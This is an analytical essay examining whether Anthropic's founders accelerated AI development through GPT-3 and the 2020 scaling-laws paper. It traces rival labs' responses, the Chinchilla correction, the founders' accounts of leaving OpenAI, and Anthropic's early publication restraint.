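The strongest evidence that the scaling laws did not depend on OpenAI comes from Baidu, the Chinese search company. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found that error fell along a power law in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to language models two years later. No theory explained how steep the curves were, but the paper concluded that the results "underscore the importance of continued computational scaling".

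Other researchers recognised this as a precedent. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) identifies the Baidu study as the most relevant earlier work and notes that the field had long known that more data helps. All eight of Anthropic's founders, counting Ben Mann, also acknowledged earlier work as co-authors of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). That paper attributes the first observation of smooth, predictable improvement to a study of tasks such as translation and speech recognition, evidently Baidu's, and mentions a second study that expressed the relationship mathematically before OpenAI's paper.

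But the Baidu study, the best example of somebody else finding the scaling laws, is not entirely independent of Amodei. He had worked for about a year in Baidu's American laboratory, where he noticed that speech recognition kept improving as he added layers, data and training time. When Patel brought up Baidu's scaling group, Amodei called it "an offshoot of the stuff we did with speech". His name is not on the study, though, and a company with large datasets and many chips could well have found the pattern without him.

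Baidu also published its curves in December 2017, and for more than two years nobody used them to justify a language model on the scale of GPT-3. Baidu announced one only after OpenAI had. So the study is good evidence that others would have found the scaling laws, but much weaker evidence that they would have spent millions of dollars acting on them in 2020.

Language models were growing quickly in the meantime. The table lists the largest models before GPT-3, according to Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper, and some later ones.

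| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion |
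| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion |

In the year after GPT-2, the record for model size rose elevenfold, and three companies other than OpenAI set the new records. This is the best support for the view that the field was already heading towards very large models. Anyone reading the list in February 2020 would have expected a larger model within the year.

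The details are less favourable to that view. T5 was about 1.4 times as large as Megatron-LM, and Turing-NLG about 1.5 times as large as T5. GPT-3, which came only three months later, was ten times as large as Turing-NLG. The series also begins with GPT-2, which Amodei's own team built. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a study of how models like GPT-3 spread to other developers, points out that Nvidia based Megatron heavily on GPT-2. The founders' work may therefore have sped up the field before GPT-3, so the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-3 does not show what the field would have done without them.

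Parameters are an imperfect measure, so Cottier also compared the computing power used in training. GPT-3 used roughly ten times the trend value for language models at the time. But jumps of that size were common. Google's 2016 translation system had used several hundred times the trend value for its date. Large companies occasionally make leaps like this, so it's plausible that another one would have done so with language models.

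Falling costs also suggest that others would have scaled up anyway. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's study, estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and that Meta's run for a model of the same size two years later cost $1.7 million. Both figures are rough, and the one for GPT-3 could be anywhere from $5 million to $33 million. A company needs much less faith in an idea to try it for $2 million than for $12 million. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which Nvidia would presumably have sold even without GPT-3. But some also came from published methods and free software, and developers may have produced part of that in response to GPT-3.

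### How other companies reacted

About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, models of similar size began to appear in quick succession. Besides those in the table, Ganguli and colleagues list models from Google, from Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China, and from Naver in South Korea. The group, which included Anthropic founders, wrote that many institutions had started to build large models "in response to the predictability afforded by scaling laws", and because the models were commercially useful. They argued that scaling laws "de-risk" the investment, since a company can spend a known amount for a fairly predictable return, which managers find easier to approve than ordinary research. They illustrated the argument with curves from the founders' own 2020 paper.

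Here all eight founders put their names to the view that scaling laws helped to prompt the building of large models. They were describing the industry and did not comment on their own responsibility. Their view is compatible with thinking that somebody else would have published the curves, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that publishing them made no difference.

Hao's *Empire of AI* describes what happened inside Google and Meta. At Google, where researchers had invented the Transformer, people were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until late 2022, when ChatGPT frightened them and they declared a "code red". At Meta, then called Facebook, researchers asked for resources to build large language models, but the leadership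 wasn't interested, so they gathered what computing power they could. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's reliance on sheer scale and expected it to reach its limits soon.

Chinese companies also noticed GPT-3. Hao writes that Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated large models as one more line of research and kept their other projects going. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without first explaining what it would be good for. The money came after ChatGPT made that clear. Hao came to believe that the same was true of Silicon Valley, where only OpenAI put unlimited sums into scaling before ChatGPT appeared.

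Google, Baidu and Huawei built very large models in 2021, as the list shows. This can be reconciled with her account if GPT-3 persuaded research departments and ChatGPT persuaded chief executives. Training one large model costs a big company a few million dollars. Reorganising the company around such models, as Google did when it merged its two AI laboratories into Google DeepMind, is a far bigger commitment.

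The greatest rush followed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost two years after the founders had left. But ChatGPT descended from GPT-3, and OpenAI trained it with the human-feedback method that Amodei and Tom Brown had helped to develop.

Evidence from inside a rival laboratory is more useful than dates because it helps explain why people acted. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, because they wanted to use them in alignment research. GPT-3, he said, "did add an organizational push". This is about the most direct evidence available, and it supports both sides, since the project already existed and GPT-3 helped it along. Hao adds that Irving brought a memo from OpenAI arguing for scaling language models and circulated it at DeepMind. So the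 project closest to being an independent rival drew on ideas from OpenAI's safety staff.

Another researcher told Cottier that other groups were training larger models every few months, with better and better results, but that "it wasn't obviously clear to everyone that scale was the main ingredient". Rethink Priorities draws the same conclusion from the case studies as a whole. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they seemed to be held back by not appreciating how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve. Rethink Priorities found little sign that anyone else was making the same discovery independently.

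People at OpenAI did worry about being beaten. One senior member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper for months, and that the wait was nerve-racking because a rival might publish first. Although this fear is good evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed, it is only weak evidence that they were right. Rethink Priorities thinks it plausible that OpenAI published sooner than it needed to so that it would be first, but does not claim to know.

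The evidence is fairly strong that GPT-3 influenced when and how hard other companies worked on large models, but very weak that they would never have built them otherwise. Google's leaders turned Dean down when GPT-3 existed but had made little money, and nobody can say what they would have decided a few years later, with cheaper chips and stronger models of their own. Interviews don't settle this either, because executives rarely know what would have changed their minds.

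### The mistake in the 2020 advice

In March 2022 *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, showed that one of the main practical recommendations of the scaling-laws paper was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had advised training very large models on "a relatively modest amount of data". Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate. A developer with ten times the computing power should train a model about 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much text, rather than follow the earlier advice and train one five times larger on only twice as much.

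According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the 2020 team erred by working out the best split of compute between model size and training data from runs that had not yet finished improving, which made large models with short training look better than they were. The corrected rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had 1.7.

A short calculation shows how large the error was. The computing power that training requires is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. For GPT-3 that product, counting both in billions, is 175 × 300, or 52,500. A model with N billion parameters and 20N billion tokens uses the same computing power when

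20N² = 52,500

which gives an N of about 51. By the later rule, OpenAI should have spent GPT-3's computing power on a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times too large for its budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, but a quarter as many parameters and four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which was over seven percentage points higher than Gopher's score.

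By 2021, laboratories in several countries were making models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues blame a recent focus on enlarging models while keeping the amount of data constant. Gopher had more parameters than GPT-3 and about as much training text. Jurassic-1 was less than 2% larger than GPT-3, which looks more like an attempt to beat GPT-3's parameter count than the result of separate research into the best size. The shared mistake suggests that these laboratories were following GPT-3, just as a teacher suspects copying when several students give the same wrong answer. If they had been moving towards large models on their own and working out the best size as they went, one would expect their models to vary more.

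The shared error is decent evidence that OpenAI's work in 2020 shaped the models that followed, but it doesn't show whether such models would have been built without that work. Other laboratories might have made the same mistake independently, since short training runs are cheap and would have misled anyone who relied on them. A record number of parameters was also good publicity. Ganguli and colleagues list prestige among the reasons for building large models, and a bigger number impresses even people who haven't read a paper on scaling. The error also doesn't show whether companies were copying the scaling-laws paper or GPT-3.

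The mistake also made the recipe less useful to rivals. A company that followed it in 2021 got a worse model than it could have had for the same money, and one that was expensive to run. But the paper's broader finding, that spending more reliably gives a better model, still held after the correction. DeepMind published that correction just over two years after the original paper, and its measurements were better, so other researchers could evidently do this kind of science once their employers cared about it.

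### OpenAI without the founders

The people most likely to have built GPT-3 without Amodei were his colleagues at OpenAI, though the "others" in this debate are usually other companies. Radford, Sutskever, Altman and Brockman all had their own reasons for wanting a larger model, and Microsoft was supplying the machines. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leadership broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis. If Anthropic's future founders had all refused to take part in 2019, OpenAI would have lost six of GPT-3's 31 authors, including the ones who led the project and built the model, but it would have kept its money, its supercomputer and most of its belief in scaling.

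This is a better defence than the one Amodei usually gives, because it doesn't require Google or Baidu to have been close behind. It would excuse the founders but not OpenAI. It is weakest on the size of the model, which by Hao's account depended heavily on Amodei's insistence. Without him OpenAI would very likely have built a successor to GPT-2, but possibly a much smaller one that was less likely to change minds at Google and DeepMind.

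## How the founders explain leaving OpenAI after GPT-3

Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI about seven months after it announced GPT-3. OpenAI kept the model, sold access to it and later made ChatGPT, so much of what people now trace to GPT-3 happened after the founders left. If they left because OpenAI was handling the technology badly, they can agree that GPT-3 had large effects and still hold others responsible for the bad ones. Amodei has explained the departure in at least five interviews since 2022 and has become much more critical of OpenAI's leaders over the years.

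### From a research bet to a lack of trust

OpenAI gave the earliest account in its December 2020 notice, reporting that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman, the chief executive, thanked him and said he looked forward to working with the new group. Amodei thanked Altman in front of the staff and told them, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity."

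Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute in March 2022 that the group had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small number of people who shared a view of AI research and safety. Her brother Dario described the bet as "basically scaling plus safety". He said they had been pursuing it inside a larger organisation and eventually decided it would be better to have one that did nothing else. Neither mentioned a quarrel, and their account made Anthropic sound like a friendly spin-off.

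In July 2023, Dario Amodei told Fortune that the group who left believed in scaling more than most people at OpenAI did, but also thought that models needed alignment work because more computing power would not give them good values. He said the people who held both beliefs "really trusted each other" and so started a company, and he made no accusations against anyone.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei rejected two popular explanations for the group's departure. He said it was "false" that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, although there had been a lot of discussion about how to do it. He also denied that they had objected to selling the technology, saying, "I was involved in commercialization." He cared whether a company did these things in a way that was "cautious, straightforward, honest", and whether safety was more than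 "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He declined to discuss anyone else's vision, but said it is "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision" and that a person with a different one should leave with people they trust and carry it out. He left open whether the other side was dishonest.

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders had accepted the scaling hypothesis, but that his group "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". By "these things" he meant making the models predictable and safe, and dealing with what people and governments might do with them. He said the group had a number of reasons for this impression, "which I won't get into in detail".

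Dario Amodei went further in June 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him what had really happened (*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He said there had been valid disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said a lack of trust had made it very hard to stay, and spoke of people whose values were not what they claimed and of "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". He didn't name Altman in that answer, but he seems to have meant mainly him.

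### How OpenAI sold GPT-3

On 11 June 2020, about two weeks after the GPT-3 paper appeared, OpenAI (2020) launched its first commercial product, a service built on GPT-3. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the service began as a free two-month trial for invited users, though OpenAI was open about intending to make money. Paid access therefore started slightly later than people often say. OpenAI's announcement lists three authors, Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder, none of whom joined Anthropic.

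OpenAI said that selling access to the model would help pay for research, including safety research, and teach the company how people use and misuse such systems before stronger ones arrived. It preferred this to publishing the model because it could still cut off a customer's access, which would be impossible once people had their own copies. OpenAI promised to review each application before it went live and to end access for harassment, spam and deception. It also said that open-ended uses, in which anyone could generate large amounts of text on any subject, were especially risky.

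On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. It described the licence as part of the partnership the companies had announced in 2019, and said that other customers would keep their access. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. At that rate, GPT-3 would take less than two months to produce as much text as OpenAI had used to train it.

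Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that several of the future founders, including Dario Amodei, privately told members of OpenAI's board that they were worried about Altman's behaviour. They believed he had already settled the decisions about the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3, while leading those who disagreed to think they still had a say. By the time they found out, it was too late to change course. Hao writes that the Amodeis described his tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". She also reports a deeper disagreement about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation.

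Hao writes that the split was about power as well as principle, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. She also writes that he regularly contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI or with Altman at Anthropic's meetings. In her view, Anthropic ended up differing from OpenAI more in style than in substance.

Hao's reporting and what Amodei told Fridman differ mostly in emphasis. She puts the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 at the centre of the dispute, while he denies that the group left over either. Her sources complained about how Altman reached the decisions, and people who helped to sell a product could still resent being misled about the terms. Amodei too said that his concern was how OpenAI did these things.

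### Whether the accounts contradict one another

Amodei seems mostly to have disclosed more over time rather than changed his story. He already spoke of trust in 2023, but only within his own group. In 2024 he raised the possibility of dishonesty and then dropped it, and in 2025 he openly said that he was leaving reasons out. Hao's book, published that year, included the complaint about Altman's honesty roughly a year before Amodei made it to Bloomberg.

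There is also some evidence that Amodei distrusted Altman before they ran rival companies. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (April 2026) described memos that OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, had compiled. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who wrote the investigation, called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". These are allegations, and Amodei and Sutskever both went on to found competitors. But if Amodei was making such notes while he worked at OpenAI, he didn't invent the grievance later to win customers.

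In 2023 he gave a shared belief in scaling and safety as the reason for leaving, but in 2026 he said that disagreement about safety would not have been enough. The earlier answer may have been true, but it left out what he now describes as the deciding factor. His farewell in December 2020 is even harder to reconcile with his later account. He told the staff then that everyone shared the same goal, and he now says that he could not trust what OpenAI's leaders said about their goals. He can hardly have fully believed both, unless he meant the staff and not the people running the company.

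He was probably being polite, as people usually are when they leave a job. That also gives us less reason to trust the other well-known line from the same speech, that he was proud of the work. If he hid his opinion of his boss, he might also have hidden doubts about the work, although nothing in his later interviews about leaving suggests that he had any.

OpenAI's prediction that the group would remain focused on research, with little interest in products, turned out to be wrong. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But OpenAI had only said "probably", and was passing on what the group had told it. Amodei's claim that he never objected to selling AI is much more consistent with what Anthropic went on to do.

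### Who is responsible for what followed

The later versions of Amodei's answers about leaving suggest that GPT-3 was fine and that its release did the harm, though he does not say so outright. In these versions, his group saw that larger models would become powerful, and built them. Such models needed careful handling that OpenAI's leaders were not providing, so the group left to do the job properly. On this account, the founders made a defensible thing and other people mishandled it, and the founders seem less at fault if those people were dishonest.

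Amodei came closest to stating the premise in the 2022 podcast, where he compared large models to infrastructure such as a cluster of computers. He called a new model blank and thought it unlikely to be aligned yet. In his view, whether its effects were good or bad depended on what people built on it. If that is right, building GPT-3 was neither good nor bad in itself, and most of the responsibility lies with whoever decided what to do with it.

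Hao provides some support for this. She dates the industry's new interest in large language models to June 2020, when OpenAI unveiled the service, rather than to the paper in May. The product plausibly impressed people more than the paper did. An executive could watch it work, and the long queue of applicants suggested that there was a market. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 to itself for a year or two, as Hao says Amodei wanted, fewer companies might have felt they had to respond.

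The GPT-3 paper and the commercial product came out so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Blaming the product's release also doesn't excuse the founders for the papers they wrote. OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters on its own computers, so a rival with access to the service could use the model but not copy it. From the two papers, the same rival could learn how language models improve with size and how OpenAI had built GPT-3. When the founders later described why institutions had started building large models, they cited the predictability of scaling laws as well as commercial usefulness. Whatever Altman did or concealed, a dispute about selling GPT-3 cannot explain why the founders had already published the method. As a reply to the charge that they accelerated AI development, their account of leaving therefore covers the money and attention that the commercial launch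 attracted, but not the publication of the method.

The argument also depends on a clearer distinction between building the model and selling it than there was in practice. In its launch announcement, OpenAI told customers that they could improve the model's performance on their own tasks with feedback from users or hired labellers. Amodei says he built GPT-2 and GPT-3 for research on learning from human feedback, and OpenAI was using that method as a selling point within two weeks of the GPT-3 paper.

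The founders did not leave to stop scaling. One of those who went with Amodei told Hao that the scaling laws had put them "on a clock", because the cost of training a leading model would keep rising and a new company that waited too long could never catch up. So the findings of the 2020 paper helped to decide when they left, and their departure led to one more company building large models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the years since had been almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things. The comparison might show which company releases its models more responsibly, but it can't show what would have happened if one of them had not built any, because both did. It also isn't a controlled experiment, because the two companies compete and Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic, a process he calls a race to the top.

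If OpenAI's leaders were as untrustworthy as Amodei now says, the founders' departure left them in full control of GPT-3 and removed several of the people most likely to object. OpenAI gave Murati joint charge of research, products and partnerships, partly because she had led the service's launch. Murati said that the company would use its models carefully in products and gain "experience with safe deployment". Altman said that its focus on safety research had "never been stronger". Amodei would presumably answer, as he told Fridman, that arguing with a boss achieves less than setting an example. Hao's reporting helps his case, since people who only seemed to have a say lost little real influence by leaving. But he and his colleagues had still given those leaders such a capable model.

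Amodei's complaint would be easier to assess if he said what a better release would have looked like. OpenAI's terms were fairly cautious on paper, with a private trial, a review of each application and the power to withdraw access. He may think that OpenAI moved too fast, that the Microsoft licence gave away too much control, or that the terms were reasonable but Altman's methods of getting his way were not. The last objection would be a good reason to leave a company, but it would have little to do with the pace of AI.

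### Whether he could have foreseen it

The argument is stronger if Amodei had no good reason to expect a quick commercial release when he was planning GPT-3 in 2019. He had some grounds for expecting caution. OpenAI had just held back the full version of GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse, and by Hao's account Altman agreed with the plan to scale up quickly and delay the release. If Altman never intended to keep that agreement, it would still be understandable that Amodei believed him.

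Amodei knew a good deal about OpenAI's finances and its main investor. Tech Brew reported in 2026 that his notes from the time of the 2019 Microsoft deal show him pressing for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. Under the clause, if another developer came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence, OpenAI would stop competing and give that developer its resources. This was his top safety demand. He deserves credit for it, but it also suggests he already saw that commercial pressure might pull the company away from its stated purpose. As a vice-president, he then planned a model that needed Microsoft's supercomputer. He could hardly have been surprised that Microsoft wanted to use the model, though he may well have been surprised by how soon OpenAI put it on sale.

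Amodei's later reasoning makes the release look even more predictable. He told Chang that because these models are so expensive to create, "it needs to be a company, it needs to have a business model". He said that a company whose business conflicts with its values must either betray them or become irrelevant, which he had learned partly from working at other companies. So anyone who builds models on this scale must eventually sell something, and in 2019 nobody at OpenAI was pushing harder for scale than Amodei. He may not have understood that building at this scale requires selling until he saw it happen with GPT-3. If so, that excuses him for not predicting the sale, but the sale still followed from the decision to build, which was largely his.

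## Restraint, secrecy and the question of regret, 2021 to 2023

At Anthropic the founders no longer had to argue with Sam Altman about what to build, publish or sell, so the rules they set for themselves are useful evidence of what they thought. If they had come to believe that GPT-3 and the scaling laws did harm, some sign of it would probably have appeared once the decisions were theirs. From 2021 to 2023 they talked about speeding AI up as something to avoid, but much less about whether they had already done it.

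### Near the front, but not ahead

When Dario and Daniela Amodei spoke to the Future of Life Institute in March 2022, Anthropic had about 35 employees and no product. The host, Lucas Perry, asked how its work fitted in when everyone was making larger models, and whether it would contribute to a race. Dario called it a balance. He said Anthropic needed large models for its safety research, but "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models "way bigger" than those of other organisations. He also said it shouldn't "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models", and should instead work on models "reasonably close to state of the art" and set an example for others.

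The limit on size would stop Anthropic from producing a startling new model, and the limit on hype would stop it from attracting money and rivals. But Amodei defined the size limit by what other laboratories were doing. If every laboratory followed it, none would leap far ahead, yet together they could still advance quickly, each building a model slightly larger than the last. Neither Perry nor Amodei mentioned that GPT-3 fits the rule badly, since it was ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind.

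Daniela Amodei had worked at Stripe, a payments company, and remembered that financial regulation had placed many checks on it even when it was tiny. In AI, she said, a company that "doesn't want to advance race dynamics" had "no clear guidelines" for avoiding it, and each lab was working it out alone.

She also explained why the founders had made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may legally put a stated public purpose ahead of its shareholders' returns. She gave the example of a shareholder who wanted Anthropic to sell a language model that the company considered unsafe. Anthropic could do more research first, and as she understood the law, the shareholder could not successfully sue. The structure does not, however, require managers to hold such a model back.

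In the same interview, Dario described a forthcoming paper by Ganguli and colleagues. Because the models improve so smoothly with size, he said, "people are really incentivized to build them and we can see that happening". But nobody could predict how a given model would behave, and he found the combination "a little disquieting". He and three of his co-founders had helped to measure this smooth improvement and publish the results. He concluded that governments needed to act, but did not mention his own part in creating the incentive.

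### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The fullest account of that decision is *Core views on AI safety*, an unsigned essay that the company published in March 2023. By then Anthropic had started to give people access to Claude, because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed.

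In the essay, Anthropic also said that it mostly did not publish its capabilities research, including work on making language models more efficient, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This is the plainest statement from these years that acceleration would be harmful. Anthropic added that it tried to be careful about demonstrating what the best models could do, even when it revealed nothing about how they worked.

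Anthropic was far more open about safety. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the company published its safety research so that other organisations could adapt it. It released software tools and about 15 hours of video lectures with an early paper on interpretability. But in August 2023, Patel asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's prospects depended on interpretability also being useful for capabilities. He said they did not, but that if it did turn out to help, "We might, for various reasons, not choose to talk about it".

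The policy is weakest on research that serves both purposes. Anthropic classed RLHF as "alignment capabilities", its term for methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. It acknowledged a long-running argument about whether RLHF "really" was safety research, since the method also makes money. Anthropic argued that it was, because later safety methods had depended on it, and it thought that showing companies a commercial benefit from alignment might persuade them to invest more in it. That may be so, but RLHF also helped to make ChatGPT. A company that withholds its methods for making models cheaper can still attract a good deal of money and competition to AI by publishing methods that make them pleasant to use.

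Holding Claude back is stronger evidence of sincerity than the publication policy, because Anthropic lost any chance of being first when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Kevin Roose (2023), a New York Times columnist who spent several weeks at the company, reports in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that employees feared how people might misuse the model. The company's essay instead treats the delay as part of its effort not to speed up the field. Both reasons could be true. Once anyone could use ChatGPT, releasing a similar model would have added less to the risk of misuse and done less to speed up the field.

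The delay lasted about a year and ended when the public state of the art had caught up enough. The rule kept Anthropic from going first but didn't limit how fast it could follow. By mid-2023, Roose writes, a leaked document showed the company seeking up to $5 billion for a model it expected to be ten times as capable as the best then available. Whether that broke its earlier promises is a question for the discussion of the argument for working at the frontier.

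The essay describes a trade-off in which safety research must not hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the best. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, the software designer Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive because it doesn't discuss anyone's incentives. He wrote that founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", so a claim that they would resist needed much more support. The criticism is slightly too strong, since Anthropic did mention its corporate governance and promised to publish commitments tying more capable models to safety standards, though these were still a plan in March 2023.

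### The big blob of compute

Amodei had been secretive about scaling long before he had a company. Around 2017, while at OpenAI, he wrote a document arguing that clever new methods do little to improve AI systems compared with a few basic ingredients, above all computing power and plenty of varied data. When he spoke again to Patel early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei*, he called it "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and said he still believed it. He said he had meant it to cover robotics and systems that learned to play games, which people were also working on at the time, as well as language models.

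Amodei's accounts of the document's contents differ a little. He remembers listing seven factors, but in 2023 he had forgotten the seventh. The six he named were the size of the model, computing power, the quantity and quality of data, the loss function (which defines what training rewards), symmetries (meaning that a network's design should suit the structure of its data), and good numerical behaviour during training. In 2026 he included the length of training and left out symmetries and the size of the model. The differences don't matter much for the idea, but Amodei has not published the document, so outsiders cannot check which version is right.

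The document's date is also uncertain. In 2026 he dated it to 2017 but also said GPT-1 had just come out, which would mean the middle of 2018. In 2023 he could not remember whether it came before or after the first Transformer paper, published in June 2017. He places it a couple of years before "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton that makes a similar argument, so 2017 is probably about right.

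The secrecy came up when Patel asked which scientist on the Manhattan Project had behaved most ethically. Amodei chose Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He admired Szilard for working it out early, keeping it secret, patenting some of it and handing it to the British Admiralty, and for later opposing the use of the bomb. Amodei had read about this around the time he wrote his own document, probably in Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which Roose found popular among Anthropic's staff. "I only showed it to a few people," Amodei said of his document, and he "showed to almost no one" some other documents. He added, "I was a bit inspired by this."

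"A bit" is a modest claim, and many people at companies write memos they never publish, so the parallel with Szilard should be read modestly. The story also comes only from Amodei, who told it some six years later, though it fits what his former colleagues told Alex Kantrowitz, that he was too concerned with keeping the technology's potential secret. By 2023 he saw no danger in releasing the document. He told Patel, "I probably should for historical reasons," and thought nobody would learn anything new from it.

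### From a private memo to a public formula

In January 2020 Amodei did more or less the opposite when he and his colleagues published the scaling laws. The paper contained measurements, a formula and advice on how to divide a computing budget, so a rival laboratory would have found it far more useful than the memo, which stated a belief.

In 1939 Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish their measurements of how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits, because that number would show whether a chain reaction was practical. A French group published its figures anyway. Similarly, the scaling exponents turned a hunch about language models into a forecast that could justify spending a lot of money. On this comparison, the team that published the scaling laws looks more like the French group than like Szilard.

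The comparison is unfair in one respect, since physicists in 1939 could see a war coming and knew roughly what kind of weapon was at stake. It also makes abstention look better than it should. Szilard is a poor model for anyone who thinks the work should not have happened at all, because he wanted to keep the method from Germany while his own side used it, and he helped persuade the American government to pursue the bomb. Karen Hao attributes a very similar plan to Amodei, which was to build GPT-3 quickly and then hold it back. Amodei admired Szilard for his secrecy and foresight.

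In their statements from these years, neither of the Amodeis directly explains why an idea worth hiding in 2017 was worth publishing as a result in 2020. Daniela came nearest in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, when she listed "scaling laws for empirical predictions" among Anthropic's areas of safety research, alongside interpretability and alignment. Dario said in the same interview that the way scaling works shapes "the landscape for how to solve safety". If knowing how fast AI will improve is safety knowledge, publishing the scaling curves was a warning. A government that had taken them seriously in 2020 would have had more time to prepare.

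This is a reasonable argument for publishing the curves, but a poor one for publishing the rest of the paper. The paper's advice on how to get the best model for a given amount of computing falls under what Anthropic later classed as capabilities research, which it prefers not to publish. The team could have warned that bigger models would keep getting better without explaining how to train them efficiently.

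There are also more ordinary explanations. Amodei could decide alone to hide the memo, but the paper involved ten authors and an employer, and researchers generally expect to publish. Baidu had shown similar curves in December 2017, so he may have felt that there was little left to protect. These are guesses that he has not offered himself. He told Patel in 2026 that he was unsure of the scaling when he first saw it in 2019, and said, "This was a 50/50 thing". So his group published the measurements when he thought scaling had a roughly even chance of leading to very powerful AI, which is a high chance for someone who took the dangers as seriously as he did.

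### The search for regret

Interviewers gave Amodei several chances to say that he regretted the work of 2020. In the Fortune (2023) interview, Jeremy Kahn told him that he had "really kicked off a lot of the research" on large language models, and asked why he had left OpenAI. Amodei did not dispute the description or express discomfort with it, and went on to explain what his group had believed. When Roose asked him to answer critics who found it hypocritical to warn about an AI race while helping to fuel it, he gave reasons for continuing to build.

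The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* is an interview of nearly two hours from October 2023. The show notes list segments on his joining OpenAI, whether scaling and safety are intertwined, whether to pause AI progress, and how GPT-3 compares with GPT-4. None of the segment titles suggests regret, but this is weak evidence because the titles leave out most of what he said.

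The table applies the three questions to the main statements from these years.

| Statement | Did the 2020 work speed AI up? | Was that bad? | Should they have acted otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei to the Future of Life Institute, on racing and hype | No answer | Racing ahead would be | No answer |
| The same interview, on smooth scaling | Partly; it gives people an incentive to build | "A little disquieting" | No answer |
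| Anthropic's 2023 essay | Partly; the scaling laws helped to justify GPT-3 | It might prefer slower progress | No answer |
| Dario Amodei to Roose | No answer | He fears what AI might do | Defends building models; no answer on 2020 |
| Dario Amodei to Patel, on causing GPUs to exist | Says Anthropic adds to demand; no answer on 2020 | A side effect to weigh | Accepts it as a cost of building |

Regret in the strict sense requires a yes to all three questions, and nobody gives one. The last column has the fewest entries. In these interviews and essays, neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei plainly expresses regret over GPT-3, though either may have done so elsewhere, since both have spoken in public many times. Interviewers are partly responsible for the gap. They asked about races, hiring and the Manhattan Project, but none of them simply asked Dario whether he should have built GPT-3.

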